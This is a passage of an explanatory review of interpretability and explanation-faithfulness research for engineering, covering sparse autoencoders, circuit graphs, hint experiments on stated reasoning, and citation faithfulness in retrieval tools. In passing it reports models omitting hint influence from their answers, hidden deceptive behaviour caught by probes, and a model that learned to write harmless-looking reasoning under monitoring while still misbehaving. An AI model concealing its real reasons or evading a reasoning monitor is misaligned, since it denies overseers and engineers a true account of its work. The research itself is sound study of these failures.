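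Chakraborty and Chen (2026), in *Do Better Scores Mean Better Physics?*, studied networks that forecast the flow around an aircraft wing section. They removed the fluctuations in velocity from the most energetic 10% of the observed flow, while keeping the average velocity the same. In all four networks, this changed the forecast more than removing fluctuations from random regions of equal area. Because removing fluctuations from an energetic region also removes more energy, Chakraborty and Chen claim only that the forecasts are sensitive to these regions, not that the networks have learned which regions matter physically.

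They also found that one network predicted the velocities more accurately than the reference model but had a much larger error in the energy of the fluctuations. A surrogate can therefore be more accurate by the usual measure and still be worse for an engineer who needs to know about turbulence or vibration.

### Why one neuron serves many concepts

Input attribution gives little information about what happens between input and output. To study this, researchers record a network's activations, the numbers its neurons produce for a particular input. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. This makes activations harder to interpret than if each neuron stood for one concept.

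The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction across many neurons. A small example shows how this can work. Suppose a layer has two neurons and must represent three concepts, A, B and C. It can assign them three directions 120 degrees apart:

- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.5, 0.87)
- C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To check for a concept, a later layer multiplies the activations by that concept's direction, adds up the results and sets a negative total to zero. If only B is present, the reading for B is 1 and the readings for A and C are −0.5, which become zero. All three concepts fit into two neurons, but the first neuron now responds to every one of them, so nobody could label it. If B and C occur together, they interfere, and each reads 0.5 instead of 1. The arrangement therefore works best for concepts that rarely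 occur together.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate concepts. It is a small network that rewrites the activations h as a longer list of features z, most of which are zero, and then rebuilds the activations from that list:

z = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

where the first term penalises bad reconstructions and the second penalises using many features at once. In the example above, a successful autoencoder would turn two unreadable neurons into three features, one for each concept. Researchers then label a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. Autoencoders have found large numbers of readable features in language models with billions of weights.

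Barez and colleagues also describe several ways in which they fail:

- **Dead features** never or almost never activate. They can make up 10% to 50% of a badly tuned autoencoder.
- **Duplicates** encode the same concept more than once.
- **Splitting** happens when a larger autoencoder breaks a feature into narrower ones. A feature for "bank" may usefully divide into river banks and investment banks, or it may become a detector for the word itself.
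- **Absorption** happens when a specific feature takes over part of a general one. A feature for words starting with S may stay silent on "short" because a feature for the word "short" is active instead.

Absorption is a particular problem when engineers use features to check a model. If a feature for lengthwise weld attachments did not activate on the crane girder question, an engineer could not conclude that the model had missed the type of attachment, because a narrower feature might have activated instead.

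The features are also unstable. When researchers retrain an autoencoder on the same data with a different random seed, often fewer than 50% of the features reappear. Common, clear features tend to reappear, while rare or specialised ones vary a lot. A feature for one row of a fatigue table would probably be rare, so anyone who found one should check that it reappears in a second run.

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that autoencoder features did worse than a linear probe at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts when the kinds of prompt were not in the training data. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect one chosen concept. The team decided to give autoencoder research a lower priority. Barez and colleagues likewise suggest probes and other supervised methods when the concept is known in advance,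 and autoencoders for exploring what a network contains. In one notably successful experiment, probes detected models' hidden deceptive behaviour, which standard behavioural tests had missed.

Combining features with attribution has had limited success. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) scored 116 autoencoder features with SHAP, then changed each feature inside the model and measured the effect. The correlation between score and size of effect was 0.26 in the linear-model part of the experiment and 0.28 in the neural-network part. SHAP scores did not correlate significantly with the direction of the effect in either part, whereas the weights of a linear probe did, with a correlation of 0.41. SHAP scores could thus help an engineer choose which features to examine, but not predict whether increasing one would raise or lower the output.

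### Features in physics models

Physics is useful for testing these methods because researchers can calculate the quantities a network should represent. *Interpreting CFD Surrogates through Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reported features in a fluid-dynamics surrogate that matched physical structures such as vortices.

Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) ran a more demanding test in *PhysSAE*. They trained 36 small networks to solve 12 physical equations and compared the autoencoder features with quantities from independent reference solutions. They repeated this with "null" networks, some untrained and some trained on other equations, to see which matches would appear anyway. For 13 of 25 quantities, the best feature matched more closely than in 95% of the null networks. Most of the other 12 were smooth quantities that almost any network can represent. The heat equation networks did not beat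 the null networks on any of their three quantities, even though their solutions were accurate to 0.1%.

The researchers then wrote down five predictions before training networks on three new equations, and all five held. In one case, a linear probe accounted for 99% of the variation in the equation's diffusion term, compared with 15% for the null networks. As expected, deleting a feature had a concentrated effect. On average, 48% to 49% of the resulting change fell in the fifth of the domain where the feature's quantity was largest, versus 21% to 26% for comparison features with the same overall effect on the solution.

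This is some of the best evidence that autoencoders can find something real, because the controls and the advance predictions make a chance match unlikely. The networks are tiny, though, with five layers of 128 neurons. Recognisable features also don't guarantee a correct answer. The networks for fast-moving convection failed to solve their equation, with an average error of 98%, yet their features still beat those of the null networks on all four quantities.

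Results for a larger model are less clear. Walrus, a transformer with 1.3 billion weights trained on 19 kinds of physical scenario, predicts the behaviour of fluids and similar systems. In *Sparse probes and murky physics*, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026) fitted an autoencoder with 22,528 features to one of its layers and looked for features that followed enstrophy, a measure of the total rotation in a flow. The best feature had a correlation of 0.85, but about 10% of features passed the significance threshold, far too many to single out the important ones.

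The threshold may have been too easy to beat, because Rosenfeld and Sonnewald set it by shuffling the enstrophy values in time. Patil and colleagues avoid shuffling because it destroys smoothness, so any smooth quantity beats the shuffled version. At an early time step, the top features picked out similar regions in two simulations, but this consistency disappeared as the flow developed. The researchers could not establish how the features relate to the model's errors, such as producing too much small-scale structure.

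*Physics Steering* (2025) identified directions in Walrus's activations that correspond to physical concepts, then added them while the model was running to see how the simulation changed. Unlike a correlation with enstrophy, this tests whether a direction influences the output.

All of these networks predict how a physical system behaves. Networks that propose designs, such as a bracket or a bicycle frame, are harder to study because there is no single correct shape whose features researchers could calculate in advance.

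### Transcoders and circuit graphs

An autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a network but not the computation that produced them. Each transformer layer contains self-attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. A transcoder learns to predict the MLP's output from its input using sparse features, so it can replace the MLP. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder can contribute to the MLP output of its own layer and every later layer.

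Replacing every MLP with its transcoder produces a replacement model that is easier for researchers to interpret than the original. According to Barez and colleagues, one such replacement for an 18-layer language model predicted the same next token as the original on only about 50% of prompts. Agreement might look better on a looser measure, such as whether the original's prediction is among the replacement's top five. Still, if the two models often predict different tokens, an explanation of one may not hold for the other.

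To explain a single prompt, researchers therefore make the replacement match the original exactly. They copy the attention patterns from the original run and add a correction at each layer for whatever the transcoder got wrong. They can then draw a circuit graph, whose points are features and whose arrows are direct influences. The strength of the arrow from feature s to feature t is

A(s → t) = z × Σ (v · Jw)

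where z is how active s is, w is what s writes at a given layer, J carries that through the fixed attention patterns to the layer where t sits, v is the direction t responds to, and the sum runs over the layers in between. An arrow is strong if s is very active and writes something t responds to.

The exact match is less impressive than it sounds, because the corrections stand for computation that nobody has explained. The graph also cannot explain the attention patterns, because they are copied. This is a serious gap for engineering work. If a model picks a value from the wrong row of a supplied table, the error may well lie in the attention patterns, which determine which tokens influence which. The graph could trace how the value got from that row to the answer without explaining why the model attended to that row.

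Anthropic's researchers, who developed the method, wrote in 2025 that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, the graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing. That success rate is useful for research, but if it applied to an engineer's 200 weld details, about 150 of them would have no useful graph.

Another obstacle is the computing needed to train transcoders, which took an estimated 3,844 hours on high-end graphics processors for a model with 9 billion weights. The number of transcoder weights also grows roughly with the square of the number of layers, so a model twice as deep needs nearly four times as many.

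Some circuits are well understood, the best known being the induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence. If a text contains A B C and later A B, the circuit predicts C. An early attention head (one of several attention units in a layer) copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C carries a trace of B. When B appears again, a later head attends to the position with that trace and makes C more likely as the next token. Researchers confirmed this in small models by switching off the heads, which impaired the copying. Larger models appear to use the same principle with more parts. A circuit of this kind could help a model copy a category from a supplied table.

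### Testing a mechanism by intervention

A circuit graph is a hypothesis until someone intervenes in the original model. Two common tests ask whether the circuit is necessary and whether it is sufficient. Barez and colleagues define them as

necessity = 1 − (performance without the circuit) / (normal performance)

sufficiency = (performance with only the circuit) / (normal performance)

Researchers remove part of a network by replacing its activations with reference values, such as averages or values from a different input. Suppose a model correctly answers 80% of a set of weld classification questions. Without the proposed circuit, it gets 20% right, so necessity is 1 − 20/80 = 0.75. With only the circuit intact, it gets 48% right, so sufficiency is 48/80 = 0.6. Researchers should repeat both tests on random parts of the same size, since damaging any part of a network can reduce its performance.

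A low score for necessity doesn't prove that a circuit is irrelevant. If a model can find the category by two routes, each of which works alone, removing either one changes nothing, so both score zero even though the model used both.

An interchange intervention is more specific. The researcher runs the model on a question about a 70 mm attachment and again on the same question with 50 mm, then copies the activations of one part of the network from the 50 mm run into the 70 mm run. If the answer changes from 71 to 80, that part carries the length or something that depends on it. If the answer doesn't change, the part may be irrelevant, or another part may carry the same information.

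Circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically explains 60% to 80% of the variation in the behaviour. The rest of the model may handle unusual cases, which matter a great deal in safety work. For example, a circuit that explains a model's answers to most weld questions could still fail to explain its answers just above a length limit.

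### Five kinds of evidence

Researchers evaluate these methods in incompatible ways. Work on autoencoders tends to report how well they reconstruct activations, while work on circuits reports how much behaviour they recover. Both often concentrate on favourable examples. Barez and colleagues propose judging all the methods on five dimensions. The right-hand column applies each dimension to the crane girder.

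| Dimension | Question | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the scores match the effects of real interventions? | Alter each part of the model and compare the change in the answer with its score |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified parts account for? | Count the weld questions on which they have a meaningful effect |
| Stability | Do the findings survive new random seeds, settings and wording? | Rephrase the question and repeat the analysis |
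| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific? | Remove them, then remove everything else, then check unrelated questions |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people predict or correct the model? | Ask engineers to predict its answer for a new weld, with and without the explanation |

The fifth dimension is separate from the other four because an explanation can be helpful without being faithful. Barez and colleagues observe that researchers often show that an explanation is understandable but pay less attention to whether it is true.

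The framework could help companies meet EXP-17, EASA's requirement for valid explanations. A company could report results on all five dimensions for its own model and task. But it would have to justify its own pass marks, since the survey sets none and acknowledges that any threshold may lack a theoretical basis. Running all the tests would also be expensive, especially those that involve people.

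### Partial coverage and false confidence

Barez and colleagues suggest that the most insidious risk of this research may be false confidence. They imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computation, finds no circuit for deception and reports that there is none, although one could be in the other 70%. An analyst could easily make a similar mistake with the crane girder by finding a path to the answer from the current fatigue table but none from the old edition, and concluding that the old edition played no part. The survey recommends stating what was examined, for instance that no such path appeared among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores.

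Researchers who search a replacement model may miss a mechanism that exists in the original model, or find a circuit that the original does not have.

Even careful work on small networks, far simpler than a language model, has needed repeated correction. In 2023, researchers explained how such networks learn group operations, a type of algebra. A second team argued in 2024 that this account was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025, a third team showed that both accounts were incomplete and offered a broader one that included them.

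Joshi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of claim that researchers tend to confuse. Observation can show that a feature is active when a certain answer appears. Intervention can show that changing the feature changes the answers on the tested prompts. Neither is enough to show what would have happened on a particular occasion if the feature had been different, or that the feature is the only cause. If removing a circuit changes a model's behaviour, that is evidence that the removal affects behaviour on the tested prompts, but not that the mechanism is located only in that circuit.

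An engineer can narrow this gap for a surrogate with a dozen inputs by testing many more cases. The possible questions to a language model are too varied for testing to cover, and other routes to the answer are hard to rule out. An intervention could confirm that the row for attachments of up to 50 mm contributed to the incorrect answer of 80. To show that nothing else contributed, the analyst would also have to account for the rest of the network, including the attention patterns and corrections that circuit graphs leave unexplained.

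## Experiments on a model's stated reasoning

Stated reasoning is the explanation engineers see most, because a language model writes it out with the answer and anyone can read it without access to the weights. Researchers often assume it is faithful to how the model reached its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers that use stated reasoning. By GPT-4o's count, 21.7% built a method or a safety argument on that assumption. Among papers on autonomous systems, 14 of 37 did. The paper illustrates the risk with a hypothetical self-driving car that detects a cyclist, classifies the cyclist as a static sign and reports no obstacles ahead. Engineers who believed the report would look for the fault in the wrong place.

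### The hint experiment

Nobody can look up the true cause of a model's answer, so researchers plant a cause and check whether the reasoning mentions it:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a particular wrong answer.
3. Keep only the cases where the answer switches to the hinted one.
4. Count the share of these cases in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

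The third step matters because a model that ignores the hint has no reason to mention it in its reasoning. For the crane girder, an engineer could ask for the fatigue category of the 70 mm attachment and get the correct 71, then ask again with a note that an earlier draft used 80. If the answer changes to 80, the note very probably caused the change. Reasoning that cites only the plate's length and the standard's table would then omit that cause.

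A model whose answers vary from run to run could also give the hinted answer by chance. *CRoS* (2026) guards against this by using only questions that the model answers correctly without the hint, and by making them open-ended instead of multiple-choice.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) first ran the experiment in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, they gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the correct option was always in the same position. According to Barez and colleagues, the models then often chose that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The pattern never appeared in the models' stated reasoning, which instead contained detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

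Reasoning models, which developers train to reason at length before answering, did somewhat better. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested two of them with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so looking thorough is not evidence that an explanation is faithful.

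### Twelve open-weight models

*Lie to Me* (Young, March 2026), the largest of these tests, covered 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download. The 498 multiple-choice questions came from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. Young excluded one kind from the main count because it only reordered the answer options. The other five changed the model's answer in 10,276 cases.

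Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint as a reason for the answer. It did in 69.7% of cases overall, with a range from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The kind of hint made almost as much difference as the model:

| What the hint told the model | Cases where the answer switched | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
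| A professor in the subject believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Tags in the prompt list this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| The answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

Models are least likely to acknowledge the two kinds of hint that a design office is most likely to supply by accident, an earlier answer and an expert opinion. An engineer might paste in last year's calculation or mention the chief engineer's view. Models most often acknowledge hints about stolen answer keys, which are rare in engineering.

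A model's size is a poor guide to its rate. Two models with 32 billion weights each scored 81.0% and 56.3%. Newer models did better than older ones in the two families where Young could compare them, which is encouraging, but two families are a small sample. A company would have to run the test on its own model and its own kind of question, because exam questions with four options are very different from a hazard analysis.

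### The rate depends on the judge

DeepSeek-R1 has at least four published acknowledgement rates. Anthropic's researchers got 39%, a 2025 study by Chua and Evans got 59%, and Young got 74.8% and 94.8% from the same set of runs. The rates differ partly because Young worded the hints more explicitly than Anthropic had, and the model itself may have changed between the studies. Young's two figures differ only because different judges scored the runs.

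In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) applied three judges to the same 10,276 cases. A program that searched for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", found acknowledgement in 74.4% of them. When a panel of three language models also reviewed the cases in which the program had found none, the rate rose to 82.6%. The third judge, Claude Sonnet 4, found acknowledgement in 69.7%.

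The judges disagreed most about the professor's opinion, where the program with the panel found acknowledgement in 97.3% of cases and Sonnet in 53.9%. They gave the same verdict 56.5% of the time, which is barely more than chance. Two judges who say yes that often would agree by accident in 0.973 × 0.539 + 0.027 × 0.461, or about 53.7%, of cases. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, compares the two figures:

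κ = (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) ≈ 0.06

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

In a typical disputed case, the model writes that the professor suggested B and that its own careful analysis also leads to B. The pattern search counts this as faithful because the text mentions the professor, while Sonnet counts it as unfaithful because the text presents the analysis as the reason for choosing B. Young thinks both readings are defensible and recommends that researchers report a range from at least two judges.

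The stricter reading is better for engineering. Suppose a model writes that an earlier draft used category 80 and that it has confirmed this from the standard. A reviewer would think that two sources agree, but the draft may have led the model to both the answer and the claimed confirmation. This is more dangerous than if the model had not mentioned the draft.

The choice of judge also affects which model looks best. Of the 12 models, Qwen3.5-27B ranked first with the program and panel but seventh with Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. *Lie to Me* calls the relative rankings stable, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. A buyer comparing two models should therefore make sure the same judge scored both. Young had no human labels to check the three judges against, so none of them is a confirmed standard.

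### Thinking text and final answer

Many reasoning models produce two texts, a long thinking text and a shorter final answer for the user. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both for words related to the hint, in 10,506 cases where the model had followed it:

| Where hint-related words appear | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both texts | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Thinking text only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
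| Final answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

In more than half the cases, the thinking text mentioned a hint that the final answer left out. The share varied from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 final answers mentioned a hint, although 93.0% of its thinking texts did. Hints about an earlier answer were mentioned only in the thinking text 72.2% of the time.

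The word search is crude because its list includes "consistent", "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which can appear in any long text about an exam question. Such false matches are far more likely in a thinking text of thousands of words than in a short answer, so the true gap is probably smaller than the gap in the table. But false matches can't easily explain why some models mention the hint in their final answers and others almost never do.

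Young suggests that training causes the gap. If developers reward only correct final answers, a model may learn to leave anything that looks suspicious out of its answer, while the thinking text is under no such pressure. The study did not test this hypothesis. Whatever the cause, an office that keeps records of AI-drafted calculations should store the thinking text as well as the answer wherever the supplier provides it.

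### Is incomplete reasoning unfaithful?

The main objection to the hint experiment is that it penalises reasoning for being incomplete. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, point out that a network carries out many computations in parallel, and a short text must omit most of them. An explanation could leave out the hint and still report other factors that contributed to the answer.

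They first reproduced the usual result on three small models, which failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of cases. Then they replaced the reasoning in those cases with three dots and asked for the answer again. If the answer changed, the reasoning must have affected it. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 72% for a larger model. By this test, much of the supposedly unfaithful reasoning did affect the answer.

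They also separated two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. Let p be the probability of the hinted answer, x the question, x′ the question with the hint, c the reasoning written without the hint and c′ the reasoning written with it. Then

direct effect = p(x′, c) − p(x, c)

effect through the reasoning = p(x, c′) − p(x, c)

The second line removes the hint from the question but keeps the reasoning the model wrote with the hint present. With the professor hint, this reasoning raised the probability of the hinted answer in all three small models and all three sets of questions, even though it never mentioned the professor. With answer tags in the prompt, most of the effect on the answer was generally direct rather than through the reasoning, which was closer to a justification after the fact.

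In the crane example, a draft with category 80 might lead the model to write that the plate counts as a short attachment, and that sentence might then lead it to assign category 80. The engineer could find the false sentence and correct it, but nothing in the text would show that the draft had prompted it. Other values from the same draft could also have affected the rest of the sheet.

A third result from Zaman and Srivastava is weaker. They generated many explanations per question and measured how often at least one of k explanations mentioned the hint. For one model, at least one of 16 explanations mentioned the professor hint almost 90% of the time. They interpret the rise as a sign that the single explanations were merely incomplete, but part of it comes from repeated sampling alone. If each explanation had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one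 of 16 would mention it is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89%. An engineer normally reads one explanation, so the 13% is the relevant figure. Their judge was also unreliable. Only 36% of the cases it marked as mentioning the hint actually did, and it found only 31% of those that did.

Barez and colleagues accept that the hint experiment can overstate the problem, and they don't ask reasoning to describe every computation. Their standard has four parts:

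- each step should affect the answer;
- the answer should depend on the steps;
- the text should include every critical cause;
- the steps should follow correct standards of reasoning, such as logic.

Reasoning that omits a decisive draft fails this standard, whether one calls it incomplete or unfaithful. That seems right for safety work, because the omitted cause is the one the reviewer needed to know about.

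Whether the written steps affect the answer also depends on the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models can keep writing long after they have settled on an answer, and that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) studies this by inserting errors into the reasoning and checking whether they carry through to what follows. Looking up a fatigue category takes a single step, so the text around it may well have no effect on the answer. A long load calculation is more likely to depend on its written steps. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) notes that no reference method exists for determining whether a particular answer depended on the written steps.

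### Predicting a model's answers from its explanations

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions, and they test whether it does. For example, if a model says it diagnosed heart disease because of a patient's age, its answer should be more likely to change for a younger patient.

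They took seven datasets on subjects such as diabetes, staff turnover and bank marketing, and turned each record into a yes-or-no question. From each dataset they drew 1,000 pairs of records that differed in at most two features. The model under test answered one question and explained its answer. Another language model then predicted the first model's answer to the paired question, once with the explanation and once without it. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and averaged the results over five predictors. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

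gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 84% with it, the gain is 4/20, or 20%.

Explanations improved the predictors' accuracy for every model. The gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, which corresponds to 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy. The results held when the predictors read the model's reasoning instead of an explanation written for users.

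The comparison with outside explanations is the strongest part of the study. Mayne and colleagues had other models that gave the same answer explain it, and these explanations helped the predictors less than the model's own did, even when the outside model was stronger. A stronger model should be at least as good at writing merely plausible justifications, so something in the self-explanations must be specific to the model that produced the answer. Mayne and colleagues attribute this to privileged self-knowledge. The same learned habits could also shape both the answers and the explanations without the model having any access to its own workings, and the explanations would still be just as useful for prediction.

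Depending on the model, between about 6% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning they led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

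In an income-prediction task, misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as common when the two people differed in education. Differences in sex, race or age hardly mattered, so social bias was not the usual cause. The researchers conclude that models mostly have trouble putting the relevant considerations into words.

An engineer could test a hazard-rating tool the same way, by reading its explanation for one driving situation, predicting its rating for a similar one, and checking the prediction. If the predictions keep failing, the explanations are a poor guide to how the tool rates hazards. Correct predictions would be weaker evidence that they are reliable, because an explanation can help an engineer predict most ratings and still omit a cause that matters only in unusual cases. In the published experiments, roughly two-thirds or more of the wrong predictions stayed wrong even with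 explanations. Those experiments also used questions with short lists of features, which are simpler than most engineering documents.

### Comparing the text with the computation

The tests so far use only a model's inputs and outputs, but researchers can also compare a model's stated reasoning with what happens inside the network. Barez and colleagues describe one such comparison, in which researchers used circuit graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The network used both a kind of lookup table, which had features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, and features that calculate. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding digit by digit and carrying the one, which is a correct way to add but omits the lookup.

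Such graphs take a lot of work, so several groups are trying to automate the comparison. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents VERITAS, a detector that translates a network's internal states into the words they make the network more likely to produce. It then tracks how strongly certain words are present at each layer and in each fifth of the reasoning, and a simple classifier classifies the pattern as closer to faithful or unfaithful examples.

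VERITAS reached an average balanced accuracy of 0.749 with a small Qwen model and 0.737 with a small Llama model. Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's accuracy on faithful texts and its accuracy on unfaithful texts, so guessing scores 0.5. The best rival methods scored 0.655 and 0.644. VERITAS did best on a collection of hint experiments, at 0.85 and 0.88, and worst on biomedical questions, at 0.64 and 0.62.

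This is real progress, but not enough for approving calculations. Suppose 100 of 1,000 explanations are unfaithful and a detector classifies 75% of both faithful and unfaithful explanations correctly. It flags 75 unfaithful explanations and misses 25, but it also flags 225 faithful ones, so three out of four alarms are false. A second problem is that Wang and colleagues recorded the internal states of the Qwen and Llama networks as they processed ready-made reasoning, most of it written by other models. Where another model had written the reasoning, the detector analysed how Qwen or Llama read the text rather than the computation that produced the answer.

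Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, compare what each step claims to rest on with what the model's predictions depend on. A language model first draws a graph of which earlier steps logically support each later one. The researchers then measure how much the model's prediction of a step depends on its supporting steps (D₂) and how much on other earlier text (D₁). The unfaithfulness score is

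D₁ / (D₁ + D₂)

To test the score, researchers privately told a model that an expert had endorsed a particular answer and instructed it not to reveal this. The score for the answer step rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on a set of mathematics problems, and from 2.9% to 6.2% on a harder set. The score therefore responds to hidden influence, though the changes are small. It was only weakly and inconsistently related to whether the answer was correct, so a good record of correct answers is little evidence that the reasoning is faithful. The score also measures only dependence on earlier steps in the text, so it could miss a fatigue category that came straight from stored knowledge.

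### Checking the steps without trusting them

Stated reasoning gives an engineer several steps to check instead of one unexplained number, which is useful even if the steps are unfaithful. For the crane girder, the model might write out the category, the stress range and the formula, and someone with the standard could quickly find that the 80 is wrong. If every step is correct and the steps lead to the result, the result is correct too.

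The reviewer has to check both the steps and the result. Barez and colleagues describe a model that calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value, 13, in the next line without comment. The final answer is right, but an engineer can't sign a calculation that contains such an error. Checking the steps and result works much better for calculations than for hazard analyses, because a reviewer can confirm that every listed hazard is real without learning that the model left one out.

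Even when the stated steps are correct, something else may have influenced the answer. Correct steps support the current result but give no assurance about the next one, where the same hidden influence could cause an error. Stated reasoning alone is therefore unlikely to satisfy EXP-17, EASA's requirement for valid explanations. Training a model to write better-looking reasoning is not a safe remedy either. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which developers added a check on the model's reasoning to the training reward, and the model learned to write harmless-looking text while it continued to misbehave.

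Engineers who suspect that something influenced a model's answer can test for it without relying on the model's reasoning. If the prompt contains an earlier draft, they can ask the same question without the draft, several times if the answers vary. If the category then changes from 80 to 71, the draft influenced the answer, even if the model's reasoning never mentioned it.

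## Checking which knowledge a model used

Engineers can test whether a supplied standard influenced a model's answer by changing the standard and asking again. Knowledge the model learned in training is harder to check, because users can't edit it as easily and usually can't see the text it came from.

For the crane girder with its 70 mm attachment, an engineer who wants to rely on a source for the fatigue category has to establish five things:

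- **The source exists and is current.** A model can cite a clause that was never written, or a table from an edition the project doesn't use.
- **It applies to this case.** The correct row covers attachments above 50 and up to 80 mm.
- **The output depended on it.** The model took the category from that row and not from stored knowledge.
- **Nothing relevant is missing.** No footnote, amendment or second standard would change the category.
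- **The dependence holds for similar questions.** The model would also use the table for the next weld.

The engineer can check that a source is current and applicable by reading it, though software can help. For example, *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) studies ways to classify conflicts between search results, including those caused by outdated information. A warning about outdated information would be useful if a search returned both editions of the Eurocode tables, but the engineer would still have to know which edition the project specifies. Reading the source can't show whether the output depended on it, because that is a question about the model.

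### Correct citations and faithful ones

Many tools use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search a collection of documents, put the passages they find into the prompt, and have the model cite them by number. This resembles the source tracing that engineers asked for in interviews, but the citations are less informative than they look.

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. A model can answer from stored knowledge and then cite a passage that agrees, which they call post-rationalisation. Their example is a model that has already learned that Berlin is the capital of Germany. It may cite a document containing that fact whether or not it used the document, and the output looks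 the same in both cases.

A model can likewise give the weld's category as 71 from its stored knowledge and cite the correct row of the supplied table. A reviewer who opens the table will find 71 there, which confirms the category but doesn't show that the model will follow the table when a new edition changes the value.

Wallat and colleagues looked for post-rationalisation by copying short phrases from Command R+'s answers into other documents and asking the questions again. The model cited the altered document for the copied phrase in 12% of cases when the document was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

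Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a smaller model and added a control that used the same documents without the copied words. In one case, the model named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him. After they added four words of that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the summary instead, although the Ledger article was still in the prompt.

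Citations moved to the altered passage in 9% to 15% of cases on three Wikipedia-based datasets and in 2.9% on a web dataset. For passages that the answer already cited elsewhere, counting any citation gave rates of 79% to 90%. The control showed that these rates reflected only how the researchers had chosen the passages, because the model cited all of them even without the copied words.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that developers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. The agents' citations were no more faithful than the original model's. The experiment could reliably detect a change of about seven percentage points, so it rules out a large improvement but not a small one.

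*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) offers a partial explanation for the cartoon citation. By changing activations inside an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it found that decisions to cite rely heavily on shallow cues, such as whether the answer and the passage mention the same person or thing. This doesn't show that the answer came from stored knowledge, since the model could have learned Ledger's name from the article and then cited the wrong passage.

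### The substitution test

A more direct test, used by Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) in *Cited but Unused*, is to take a value that appears in both the answer and the supplied passages, replace it throughout the passages with a false one, and ask the question again. The model used the passages if it gives the false value, and stored knowledge if it repeats the original.

For the crane girder, suppose the model gives the correct category, 71, and a life of 3.31 million cycles. The engineer makes a test copy of the supplied table, changes the 71 to 63, and asks the same question. At a stress range of 60 MPa, the life should now be

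N = 2,000,000 × (63/60)³ = 2.32 million cycles

| Category in the new answer | Life, in cycles | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 63 | 2.32 million | The model used the supplied table |
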